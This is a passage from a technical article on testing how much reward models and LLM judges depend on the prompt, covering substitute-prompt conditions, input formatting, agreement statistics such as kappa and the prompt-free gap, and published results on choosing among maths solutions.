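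In a small dataset, these searches may not find a prompt close to the original. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski searched 519 prompts, one reward model's scores fell by an average of 3.04 standard deviations with the nearest prompts by embedding, almost as much as the 3.16 with random ones. In a large dataset, the nearest prompt may be so close that one of the responses answers it. The long answer is correct for the question about common sea creatures, so a model should switch to it. The rainforest prompt shares more words with the original, but there is no correct verdict under it. Averaging the two cases would hide this difference, so people or LLM judges should label at least a sample of the nearest prompts.

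For the related-task condition, a language model writes new prompts on the same subject that ask for something else. This tests whether the reward model uses the request and not only the topic. For example, a related prompt might ask how dolphins and sharks breathe, which neither ocean answer explains, although both mention the animals. Qwen3-8B wrote three related tasks for every prompt in Poolwise. The researchers also tried three finer variations on some prompts: a question covering part of the original, a broader question that includes it, and a question from a different domain. The original response usually still partly answers the broader question, so a good reward model's score should change only slightly.

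Generated prompts may also differ in style from prompts that people wrote, and a reward model could react to the style. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked for this by scoring the stock reply under each original prompt and its three related tasks. If style made no difference, the reply should score highest under the original prompt about 25% of the time. Five of the seven models were close to that, but for the other two the figures were 43% and 47%. A reaction to style is a problem for measurements of how far a score falls. In a test of verdicts, a reaction to the prompt's style alone cancels out because it affects both responses equally.

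### Changed details and paraphrases

Changing "two" to "three" in the ocean prompt leaves almost all of it intact but reverses the correct verdict, so the two prompts and two answers form an item of a label-reversing set. A model that switches to the long answer has used the number correctly. Changing this one detail is therefore more informative than any of the conditions in which neither answer fits.

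Changing a detail in the prompt doesn't always reverse the label. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, replaced the numbers in maths questions with random values, so the previously correct solutions used the wrong numbers, just as the incorrect ones did. A change like this can show that a model's scores respond to the numbers, but not that the model would pick the right solution. A failure on one detail is also narrow evidence, since a model might overlook "two" and still penalise an answer about birds. The set should therefore include changes to numbers, formats, names and exclusions.

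Paraphrasing the prompt serves as a control because it changes the wording but not the request. An ideal model would give the same verdict every time, so the share of verdicts that change shows how much of the change in other conditions might be a reaction to wording. *RMGAP* uses two paraphrases of each prompt. Poolwise uses three and rejects any that repeat the original or have fewer than five words. After a second attempt, 50 of its 519 prompts still had no valid paraphrase. These were mostly long, with a median of 113 words against 40 for the rest, so the control covers long prompts less well. A separate language model judged that 90% of the paraphrases preserved the task. Some of the other 10% may have changed the request, and a changed verdict on those would not be an error.

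Even paraphrasing, which serves as the control, can change a reward model's verdicts. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase both the prompts and the responses in RewardBench. The accuracy of a reward model with standard training fell by 5.0 percentage points on chat, 6.6 on difficult chat, 11.8 on safety and 4.9 on reasoning, so its verdict changed on at least that share of the pairs in each category. Part of the effect may come from the rewritten responses, so the control in a prompt-removal test should paraphrase only the prompt.

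### Formatting the input

A reward model receives the prompt and response as one sequence of tokens. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models on altered inputs, describes a typical layout: a start marker, the prompt, an end marker, the response and a final end marker. If $h_{\text{end}}$ is the model's internal representation of the last marker and $W$ is a set of learned weights, the score is

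$$r(x,y) = W \cdot h_{\text{end}}$$

so anything the prompt contributes must reach that one position. Models built for conversation use a chat template, which wraps each turn in markers showing whether it comes from the user or the assistant.

A formatting mistake can make a reward model appear to ignore prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski deleted the end marker, the average fall in score under random prompts shrank from 3.16 to 0.51 standard deviations for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. It also shrank, by varying amounts, for the other four main models that use such a marker. Deleting the start marker made a difference of at most 0.12. *Reward Auditor* uses each model's official default configuration where one exists, which is a sensible rule for every condition of a prompt-removal test.

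For the empty-prompt condition, the tester can leave the user's turn blank or remove it entirely. A blank turn is the better default, since removing the turn changes the input's structure as well as its content, and some templates reject a conversation that opens with the assistant. With either method, inspecting the finished text for a few pairs is useful because some templates insert a default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) when the tester supplies none.

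The system prompt has to be removed or replaced along with the prompt if it describes the task, but it can stay if it only asks the assistant to be helpful. If the system prompt for the ocean question asked for the fewest possible words, leaving it in place would preserve a reason to prefer the short answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a language model revise its answers using an LLM judge's feedback. When the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints on the answer, as if they were in a system prompt it wasn't shown, its feedback did nearly as much damage as feedback from a judge that saw no task at all.

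In a conversation with several turns, the prompt is everything before the final response. Earlier turns can affect the score a great deal. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept only the user's last turn, the final response's score changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average, depending on the model. Removing only the user's last turn would leave the topic visible in the earlier ones, so the tester should replace the whole history or use only single-turn prompts.

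Input limits can also distort the comparison. Software that shortens long inputs may cut from the right, where the response is, so a long substitute prompt can push out part of the response. If it cuts from the left instead, the model may lose the prompt in the original condition too, which would artificially raise verdict agreement. Poolwise cut from the right at 4,096 tokens, but its longest input in these conditions had 3,746, so nothing was cut. The simplest remedy is to drop a pair from every condition if any version of it exceeds the limit.

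Some responses quote the question. If the short answer had been "Two animal species that live in the ocean are the dolphin and the shark", deleting the prompt would have removed almost no information. Editing out the repeated words would alter the response and perhaps its quality. Flagging pairs in which a response shares a long run of words with the prompt, and reporting their results separately, is safer. For these pairs, replacing the prompt is more useful than removing it, because the quoted question then conflicts with the new prompt.

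### Instructions for an LLM judge

Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge needs instructions, and these usually assume there is a question. Under the template in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the judge evaluates two responses "to the user question displayed below". It must choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions or declare a tie, and relevance is one of the criteria. The template also has a labelled slot for the question.

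If the tester deletes only the question, the judge is left with an instruction it can't carry out. It might guess the question, declare a tie because it can't assess relevance, or report that something is missing. Adding a sentence to explain that the question is unavailable doesn't solve the problem, because it can lead the judge to reconstruct the question or favour whichever answer makes sense on its own. In either case, the instructions have changed along with the prompt, so either change could explain a different verdict.

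The solution is to use the same instructions in every condition, including the original one, and never mention a question in them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) comes close, with a system message that begins "You are an impartial evaluator" and a standard criterion under which the judge chooses the better or correct response. Another neutral wording would be "Which of these two responses is better? Answer A or B." In the original condition, the user's prompt appears above the responses. In the empty-prompt condition, both the prompt and any label for it are removed, because a "User question" heading with nothing under it would draw attention to the missing prompt.

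Neutral instructions may make the judge less accurate when the question is present. Running the usual template on the original pairs as well would show how much the neutral wording lowers accuracy.

The answer format also matters. If ties are allowed, a judge that can't see the question may declare many, and the measured agreement will depend on how the tester counts them. The judges in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* give a single letter, and the researchers record the probability of each letter. This forces a choice but also shows when the preference is close to even. Showing the judge the responses in both orders matters most when the question is missing, because position can more easily change a weak preference.

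### When a missing prompt is an unfamiliar input

The main technical objection to these tests is that a reward model was probably never trained on inputs with a missing prompt, so its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary inputs. If the verdict changes, the cause might be the strange input rather than the loss of information. If it stays the same, the model might be relying on the responses only because it has nothing else to use. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge part of the problem, noting that their generic prompt may also shift the input away from the usual distribution.

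The objection is serious, and replacing the prompt only partly avoids it. A random prompt is ordinary text, but in a typical training pair, both responses address the prompt, so a pair in which neither does is also unusual. Changed details and paraphrases stay much closer to the training data.

The best reply is to run several conditions that are unusual in different ways. If a model's verdicts rarely change under empty, generic or random prompts or related tasks, and also don't change when a single detail reverses the label, the strangeness of any one input is unlikely to be the reason. Poolwise offers some support for this approach. On HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with human helpfulness ratings, generic, random and nearest prompts each weakened the link between score and rating among responses to the same prompt for all six main models.

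Removing, swapping and altering the question can give different results, so relying on only one of these tests can lead to the wrong conclusion. Xu and colleagues tried all three on a small reward model for maths, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Removing the question changed the solutions' scores least, swapping in another question changed them more, and altering its numbers generally changed them most, especially on grade-school problems. These changes could partly reflect a shift common to all solutions, but the rankings followed a similar pattern. Across sets of 4 to 32 solutions to the same problem, removing the question changed the original ranking less than swapping it did.

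This model probably uses the question, since it reacted to new numbers in it, but a test that only removed the question might have suggested that it hardly does. The solutions seem to contain enough of the problem for the model to manage without the question, but it seems to compare the two when both are present. Kumar and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models that answered questions. Two models scored 31.6% and 44.6% with no supporting material, but only 20.0% and 20.4% with irrelevant material. Answering questions isn't the same as judging responses, but the result is another reason not to treat a wrong input as equivalent to a missing one.

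An LLM judge's output probabilities can also show more directly that an input is causing problems. A judge that rates responses from 1 to 5 should put nearly all of its probability on those five digits. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct put less than 90% on them for 8.2% of the HelpSteer responses when paired with their own prompts and for 23.9% when paired with substituted prompts. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.2% and 0.3%. Changed verdicts from Llama are therefore harder to interpret than those from Qwen.

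A reward model's single score gives no such warning, but the response-only baseline can help. The baseline is trained without prompts, so an input without one is normal for it. Suppose it reaches 65% accuracy, while a reward model built from the same language model and trained on the same pairs reaches only 54% with empty prompts. The reward model is then missing clues in the responses. It may never have learned them because it relied on the prompt, or the blank turn may be disrupting it. If its accuracy recovers when "Please respond." replaces the blank turn, disruption is the more likely cause.

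## Measuring how much the verdict depends on the prompt

After scoring, the tester has four numbers for each pair: the scores of both responses under the original prompt $x$ and under its substitute $x'$. Over $n$ pairs, verdict agreement is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}\Delta r(x_i)=\operatorname{sign}\Delta r(x'_i)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Agreement needs no labels, so a tester can compute it for any set of pairs. If the pairs have labels, the tester can also compute accuracy without the prompt, which is the share of pairs on which the model picks the chosen response. Agreement shows how often removing the prompt changed the verdict, and the difference between accuracy with and without the prompt shows whether most of those changes were from correct to incorrect.

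### Why gaps are safer than scores

A simpler approach is to measure how much the scores change. Xu and colleagues first took the absolute difference between a solution's score before and after each edit to the input, then compared rankings. Scores and verdicts can give opposite impressions, as two invented models show.

| Model and prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Gap | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
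| Model A, original | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Response 1 |
| Model A, generic | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Response 1 |
| Model B, original | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | Response 1 |
| Model B, generic | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.1 | Response 2 |

Model A's scores fall by 3.0 and its verdict stays the same. Model B's scores move by only 0.1 and its verdict flips. To see why, take the response's own score $s(y)$ and the prompt shift $b(x)$, and add a term $m(x,y)$ for how the prompt and response fit together:

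$$r(x,y) = s(y) + b(x) + m(x,y)$$

Replacing the prompt $x$ with $x'$ changes a response's score by $b(x')-b(x)$ plus the change in $m$. Since $b$ is the same for both responses, it cancels in the gap between their scores, and the gap changes only if $m$ changes by different amounts for the two responses. Model A's drop of 3.0 is entirely a change in $b$.

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when the scores of all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that part of any measured score drop is therefore undetermined. A model trained to predict human ratings is more constrained, because its loss rises when its scores move away from the average rating for a prompt. The same score drop may therefore mean different things in models trained differently.

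The shift does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on HelpSteer by subtracting from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. Every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, so verdict agreement was 100%, but 23% to 50% of the 454 selected responses changed, depending on the model. The average helpfulness of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

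Some reward models return a probability instead of an unbounded score. In the setup Xu and colleagues describe, for example, the model estimates the chance that a solution is correct. Adding the same amount to two underlying scores changes the gap between their probabilities. Scores of 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73, a gap of 0.15. Adding 3 to both scores gives 0.993 and 0.982, a gap of 0.01. The verdict does not change, but a tester comparing gap sizes should first convert the probabilities back to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

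### Reading agreement alongside accuracy

Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of pairs with the prompt and on 70% without it. The bounds given earlier, $a+b-1$ and $1-|a-b|$, put agreement between 60% and 80%. If the errors in the two conditions are independent, agreement is $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3$, or 66%.

Now suppose the tester observes 78%. Together with the two accuracies, this determines the whole table:

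| | Right without the prompt | Wrong without the prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the prompt | 69% | 21% | 90% |
| Wrong with the prompt | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Removing the prompt turned 21% of verdicts from right to wrong and only 1% from wrong to right. If accuracy had been 80% both with and without the prompt, the same 78% agreement would have meant that 11% of verdicts changed in each direction. The prompt would then have affected just as many verdicts without making the model more accurate.

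Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for the agreement $A_e$ that independent errors would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{A-A_e}{1-A_e} = \frac{0.78-0.66}{1-0.66} \approx 0.35$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The observed kappa of 0.35 is close to the maximum possible here, which is 0.41 because agreement cannot exceed 80% with these accuracies.

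Kappa also depends on how the tester records the verdicts. In the calculation above, each verdict was recorded as right or wrong. Suppose the tester instead randomly labels the two responses in each pair A and B, and records which letter the model picks. Each letter then gets about half the verdicts in both conditions, so chance agreement is 50% and the same 78% agreement gives a kappa of 0.56. A published kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

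Independence is also an unrealistic baseline, because some pairs are easier than others. Suppose the model's accuracy on an easy half of the pairs is 98% with the prompt and 90% without it, and its accuracy on the hard half is 82% with the prompt and 50% without it. The overall accuracies are still 90% and 70%. Even if the errors were independent within each half, agreement would be 69%, not 66%. A small positive kappa may therefore show only that easy pairs are easy in both conditions.

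### Setting the top of the scale with paraphrases

At the other end of the scale, agreement under the paraphrase control is a more realistic reference than 100%. With $A_p$ for that agreement, the tester can place the result between the two references:

$$\frac{A-A_e}{A_p-A_e}$$

If paraphrasing the prompt leaves 94% of verdicts unchanged, 78% agreement without the prompt is 43% of the way from chance (66%) to the paraphrase level. The model changes its verdict on 22% of pairs when the prompt is missing and on 6% when only the wording changes, so most of the effect comes from losing the request. If paraphrasing leaves only 82% unchanged, 78% agreement is 75% of the way from chance to the paraphrase level, and sensitivity to wording could account for most of the changes.

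The fraction is convenient, but it has no standard interpretation and becomes unstable when the two references are close together, so it is best to report the three agreement figures as well. The tester should compute all of them on the same pairs, because a set with many near-ties lowers agreement under every condition, including paraphrase.

### Rankings of more than two responses

With $N$ responses to one prompt, the tester can compare whole rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of response pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, it is just verdict agreement on another scale:

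$$\tau = 2A-1$$

Xu and colleagues used a different measure, Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_j$ is the difference between response $j$'s positions in the two rankings, then without ties

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rho squares the differences in rank, so it gives more weight to a response that moves a long way. When the top two of four responses trade places, five of the six pairs keep their order, so agreement is 83%, tau is 0.67 and rho is 0.80. Swapping the bottom two gives the same values. Only the first swap matters for best-of-N selection, because it changes which response the user gets. For that use, the tester should also report how often the top response stays the same. The accuracy of the selected answers can't replace this figure, because accuracy doesn't change when the model switches from one correct solution to another.

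When Xu and colleagues removed the question from maths problems, the Spearman correlation between the new and original rankings rose as the number of solutions grew from 4 to 32. They read this as greater consistency in larger sets. Some of the rise may come from the statistic itself, since Spearman's coefficient tends to be lower in small samples. If the scores with and without the question followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the expected coefficient would be about 0.78 for 4 solutions and 0.88 for 32, even though the model behaved the same way. The expected Kendall's tau would be 0.71 in both cases, so tau is better for comparing sets of different sizes.

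### When the prompt moves the gap but not the verdict

A verdict records only the sign of the gap, so it can miss an effect of the prompt that is too small to reverse the preference. Label-reversing items make such effects visible. Take an item in which response 1 is better under prompt 1 and response 2 is better under prompt 2, with these invented scores:

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Gap (1 minus 2) | Correct sign |
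|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | positive |
| Prompt 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | negative |

The model prefers response 1 both times, so agreement between the two prompts is 100%, the same as for a model that ignores prompts. But a model whose ranking ignored the prompt would have produced equal gaps. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the two gaps, and take their average and half their difference:

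$$u = \frac{g_1+g_2}{2} = 0.35, \qquad v = \frac{g_1-g_2}{2} = 0.15$$

The average gap, 0.35, is the model's preference for response 1 regardless of which of the two prompts it receives. Each prompt moves the gap by 0.15 in the correct direction, up to 0.5 under prompt 1 and down to 0.2 under prompt 2. The model uses the prompt, but the effect is too weak to overcome its preference for response 1.

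The model gets both comparisons right only if $v > |u|$. It can fail because its constant preference $u$ is too large or because $v$ is not positive. Here $v$ is positive, and removing the constant preference of 0.35 would leave gaps of 0.15 and −0.15, both correct. Removing the preference would not help if $v$ were zero, because the model would not be responding to the difference between the prompts, or if $v$ were negative, because it would be responding in the wrong direction.

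A tester can report the share of items on which $v$ is positive alongside the share on which both verdicts are right. If the model only reacted randomly to wording, $v$ would be positive about half the time. A model with a positive $v$ on 90% of items and both verdicts right on 40% usually responds correctly to the prompt, but often too weakly to get both verdicts right. Computing $v$ from two paraphrases of the same prompt shows how large $v$ can be due to wording alone.

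### The prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues extend this kind of split to any number of prompts. They divide the reward gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a prompt-free gap $g$, which is the same under every prompt. Such a split could go many ways, since adding 1 to one part and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the total unchanged. To settle on one, they require the prompt-dependent part to favour neither response on average. The prompt-free gap is the value that, subtracted from the gaps under all plausible prompts, makes the average preference probability one half:

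$$\sum_x P(x \mid y_1,y_2)\;\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-g\big) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The weight $P(x \mid y_1,y_2)$ is the probability that $x$ was the prompt, given the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. Subtracting $g$ from the gap $\Delta r$ leaves the prompt-related part, $\Delta r - g$.

Mao and colleagues justify the one-half condition with information theory. They consider a preference label drawn at random from the prompt-related part, and require it to carry no information about the model's average preference between the two responses. A useless split also meets this requirement, because if the prompt-related part is infinitely large for every pair, the label never varies. They therefore also require the label to be as uncertain as possible, and they prove that the one-half condition satisfies both requirements.

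There is no general formula for $g$, but it is easy to find by binary search, because raising $g$ always lowers the average probability. The search starts with the widest range the gap could have, tries the midpoint, and keeps the upper half if the average is above 0.5 or the lower half otherwise. Suppose the scores lie between −2 and 2, and the gaps under three equally weighted prompts are 3, 0.2 and −0.2:

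| Trial value of $g$ | Average probability | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.474 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.561 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.516 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 0.495 | 0.75 to 0.875 |

Further steps converge on about 0.85. Subtracting this from the three gaps leaves 2.15, −0.65 and −1.05. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.90, 0.34 and 0.26, which average one half. The ordinary mean of the three gaps is 1.0. The prompt-free gap is lower because the probability curve flattens, which limits the influence of a single extreme gap. If the gap of 3 grew to 30, the mean would rise to 10 but the prompt-free gap only to 1.11. For two equally weighted prompts the two methods always agree, so the crossed item above has a prompt-free gap of exactly 0.35.

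### Why not take a simple average?

Mao and colleagues consider the simpler method of averaging each response's score over prompts, and reject it using an extreme example. For 0.1% of prompts, response 1 scores a million and response 2 scores 0. For all the others, response 1 scores 0 and response 2 scores 1. Response 1 has the higher average, 1,000 against 0.999, although response 2 scores higher for 99.9% of prompts. Solving the one-half condition for this example gives a prompt-free gap of about −1, which correctly favours response 2.

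They attribute the problem to the arbitrary shift $b(x)$, which makes scores under different prompts incomparable. That is a good reason not to average the two responses' scores over different sets of prompts. But if both are averaged over the same prompts with the same weights, as in the example, the shift cancels. One enormous gap distorts the average in that example. Real gaps are rarely so extreme, and where they are all small, the probability curve is nearly straight, so the mean gap is a reasonable approximation. A tester could report both the mean gap and the probability-based average, and look for outliers where they differ.

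### Weighting the prompts

The weights keep implausible prompts from counting as much as plausible ones. A request for a cover letter would almost never produce two answers about ocean animals, so the gap under that request says little about the model's usual preference between them. By Bayes' rule, if the same language model wrote both responses independently,

$$P(x \mid y_1,y_2) \propto P(x)\,P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x)$$

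The last two factors are products of the probabilities the language model gave to each successive token, so a tester with access to that model can compute them exactly.

For long responses, exact weights may keep the measure from detecting the model's use of the prompt. If each of 200 tokens is on average 10% more likely under the original prompt than under another one, the original gets about 190 million times the weight. The prompt-free gap is then almost equal to the original gap, so the whole preference is attributed to the responses, however much the model used the prompt. Mao and colleagues acknowledge the limiting case in which only one prompt counts, and describe the result as a pessimistic estimate.

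For datasets without generation probabilities, they give the original prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the rest equally among the other $K-1$ prompts. (Their printed formula subtracts $g$ only under the original prompt, but the definition requires subtracting it under all of them.) The result depends heavily on $p$. In the example, if the gap under the original prompt is 3, the prompt-free gap is 0.85 with $p$ at one third, 1.51 at one half and 2.80 at 0.9, so a prompt-free gap means little without its weights. For a test, equal weights on the original and several related prompts are a sensible default, and repeating the test with a second value of $p$ shows how much the conclusion depends on the weights.

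### Limits of the additive form

The decomposition assumes that the two parts of the score are added together, but a real reward model may combine them differently. To test such a case, Mao and colleagues simulated a model that multiplies a length term by a term for how well the response suits the prompt. Suppose one response has a length term of 2 and the other 1, while the suitability term is 1.0 for the better response and 0.1 for the worse. When the prompt favours the longer response, the gap is $2.0-0.1=1.9$, and when it favours the shorter one, the gap is $0.2-1.0=-0.8$. Averaging these with equal weights gives a prompt-free gap of 0.55, which has the right sign but is smaller than the difference of 1 between the length terms. In the simulation, most pairs with a shorter chosen response still had smaller prompt-free gaps, as they should have. Mao and colleagues therefore use only the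 prompt-free gap, as a guide to which pairs to train on, and don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

Searching for $g$ separately for each pair also means that the results may not correspond to any single set of scores for the responses. Suppose that, under three equally weighted prompts, one response beats a second by 3, 0 and 0, and the second beats a third by 0, 3 and 0. The first then beats the third by 3, 3 and 0. The prompt-free gaps for these pairs are 0.84, 0.84 and 2.16. With a single set of scores, the first two gaps would add up to the third, but they add up to 1.68. Prompt-free gaps are therefore better suited to describing pairs than to ranking many responses.

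Like verdict agreement, the prompt-free gap is most informative on response pairs that can't be judged without the prompt, because a large gap doesn't indicate a fault in the reward model when one response is worse under any prompt.

### Ties and near-zero gaps

Verdict agreement requires a judge to score one response above the other, but LLM judges often give both the same rating, and averaging many ratings only partly solves this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored two commercial judges by the mean of ten sampled ratings and still found ties on 27% and 36% of the pairs. They count a tie as an error when they compute accuracy. A similar rule for agreement can greatly affect the result. If a judge gives ties on 30% of pairs without the prompt and none with it, counting each tie as a disagreement limits agreement to 70%, even if every other verdict stays the same. It is clearer to report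 the tie rate in each condition, compute agreement on the pairs without ties, and check whether the conclusion changes when a tie in one condition counts as half a match.

Rounding can also produce ties. Developers often run reward models in bf16, a number format with about two to three significant digits. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.03125 apart, so the *RM-Bench* scores of 4.48 and 4.47 for the two accounts of Schrödinger's cat would both round to 4.46875. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three models with a more precise format on different hardware, and the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher. A correlation of 0.9996 still allows typical differences of nearly 0.03 standard deviations, enough to reverse the closest verdicts.

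Wording has a larger effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that switching between three paraphrases of the prompt accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in scores for seven reward models. At 3% of the variance, each score typically shifts by about 17% of a standard deviation, and if the two responses' scores shift independently, the gap between them moves by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the shift is probably common to both responses and cancels, so a quarter is a rough upper estimate at that level of variance. Rewording the prompt can therefore change the verdict on a pair with close scores, even when the model's scores are very stable.

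To keep these pairs from deciding the result, the tester can measure how much each gap varies across paraphrases and report agreement separately for pairs whose original gap is clearly larger than this variation. The tester should set the cut-off from the paraphrases and not from the results with the prompt missing, since otherwise the tester could raise or lower agreement by moving the cut-off.

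### Answer order for LLM judges

When an LLM judge sees each pair in both orders, the tester has to combine the two results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recorded the probability of the answer "A", scaled so that the probabilities of "A" and "B" add to 1, and averaged over both orders. If $p_{12}$ and $p_{21}$ are the probabilities of choosing response 1 when it comes first and second, respectively, the combined preference is $(p_{12}+p_{21})/2$. For example, values of 0.80 and 0.35 average to 0.575, a slight preference for response 1, although the judge picked the response shown first both times.

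Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities gives the same verdict and a number that behaves more like a reward gap. If the order adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever response comes first, that amount cancels in the average. Mao and colleagues left pairwise judges out of their method because the effect of order makes the implied rewards hard to interpret, but averaging the log-odds removes much of this difficulty if the effect is roughly additive. They also left out implicit reward models, which score a response by how much more probable it is under a fine-tuned language model than under a reference model. This ratio can become very unstable when the prompt and response don't match.

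The tester should also report how often the judge gives the same verdict when the two responses are shown in the opposite order. This rate can be very low when the responses are hard to tell apart. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared a language model with lightly fine-tuned versions of itself, one judge was consistent on 22% to 27% of prompts and another on 8% to 12%. If consistency falls sharply when the prompt is removed, many of the changed verdicts probably occur because the judge has only a weak preference and the order of the responses sways it.

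### Confidence intervals

Pairs that share a prompt are not independent observations. If the model misinterprets a prompt, it may give the wrong verdict on every pair under that prompt. The 378 HelpSteer prompts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used have four responses each, which makes 2,268 pairs. If all the pairs were independent, an agreement of 78% would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. If the six pairs under each prompt always changed together, the margin would be 4.2 points. The true margin is usually between these two values.

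The tester can find this interval with the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The tester draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, and includes all of each drawn prompt's pairs, with their verdicts under every condition. The tester then recomputes the measure on this new set and repeats the process, say, 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For kappa, or for the position between chance and paraphrase agreement, the tester has to recalculate every part of the formula for each new set.

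Each draw has to keep related prompts together. A crossed item and its two prompts count as one unit, as do all the turns from one conversation. When the tester compares two reward models, both should use the same draws. Prompts that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, so sharing the draws makes the difference between the models more precise than either figure alone. If each pair has four random substitutes, the tester should average over them within the pair, since counting them as four observations would make the interval too narrow.

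An interval built this way accounts for the choice of prompts but not for randomness in training. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with the same settings but different random seeds, the copies disagreed on 15% to 19% of pairs, even though each copy had the prompt. That rate is not far below the 22% of verdicts that changed in the example above. So to compare two training methods, they trained five copies with each method and resampled the copies as well as the prompts.

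## What published tests have found

Published tests differ on how much reward models appear to depend on the prompt, partly because they measure different things. The results from mathematics are the easiest to interpret, because an answer is either right or wrong. Xu and colleagues used reward models to choose among sampled solutions. They measured how often the chosen solution was right when the model was given the question, no question, or a question belonging to another solution.

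### Choosing among maths solutions

Xu and colleagues tested four reward models. They used two from the Skywork-o1 series to choose among solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a language model specialised in mathematics. They used the other two, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to choose among solutions by a much weaker Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One of the two Llama-based reward models is an outcome model, which scores a solution as a whole. The other three reward models are process models, which score every step, and the researchers used the score of the last step.

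The accuracies below are averages over four datasets that range from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems. A fifth dataset, GaoKao-2023-En, and the condition with altered numbers appear only in the measurements of how far scores moved. Without selection, accuracy averaged 64.4% for the Qwen model and 24.8% for the Llama model. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the share of the gain from selection that remained after the question was removed.

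| Reward model | N | Own question | No question | Another question | Gain kept without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 4 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 50% |
| Skywork 1.5B | 8 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 89% |
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 81% |
| Skywork 7B | 4 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 79% |
| Skywork 7B | 8 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 | 61% |
| Skywork 7B | 16 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 93% |
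| Llama outcome model | 4 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 25.4 | 71% |
| Llama outcome model | 8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 71% |
| Llama process model | 4 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 23.1 | 91% |
| Llama process model | 8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 77% |

The Skywork percentages are too noisy to take at face value. At N=16, selection with the 1.5B model added only 2.1 points, because the Qwen model already solved 95.7% of the GSM8K problems on its own. Removing the question raised accuracy on MATH500 from 85.4% to 86.0% (three problems out of 500) and lowered it on Minerva Math from 38.6% to 37.1% (four problems out of 272). Hiding the question is unlikely to help a reward model, so differences of this size are probably chance. Xu and colleagues report no error bars, but each of these averages has a standard error of about one point from sampling alone. Comparisons on the same problems are somewhat more precise, but not enough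 to distinguish 81% from 50%.

The results for the Llama outcome model are more informative. Selection at N=8 added 10.4 points, and 71% of that gain remained without the question. On GSM8K alone, accuracy was 74.7% with the question and 68.6% without it, a difference too large to be noise. Xu and colleagues describe the loss from removing the question as minor and conclude that the question matters little. But in the same experiment, removing half of every solution lowered this model's average about as much as removing the question did, to 32.2% without the first half and 32.6% without the second.

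Replacing the question with a wrong one lowered accuracy far more than removing it. With the wrong question, both Llama models fell to about the accuracy of no selection, as did the 7B Skywork model at N=8. A reward model that ranked solutions without using the question would have the same accuracy in all three conditions, so these models do use the question.

Some of the averages with the wrong question are below 24.8%, which Xu and colleagues present as worse than not selecting at all. The reward models may still have done no worse than a random pick, because 24.8% may be higher than a random pick would score. They don't explain how the Llama model generated the unselected answers. If it always took the most probable next token, those answers were probably more accurate than a random pick from the more varied samples that the reward models chose from. This uncertainty makes little difference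 to the outcome model's result without the question. If a random pick would have been right 23% of the time, the model would have kept 75% of its gain instead of 71%.

These accuracies don't measure how often a model's choice changed. On GSM8K, where the outcome model's accuracies were 74.7% and 68.6%, its two choices could have been both right or both wrong on anywhere from 43.3% to 93.9% of the problems.

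### Reward gaps under random prompts

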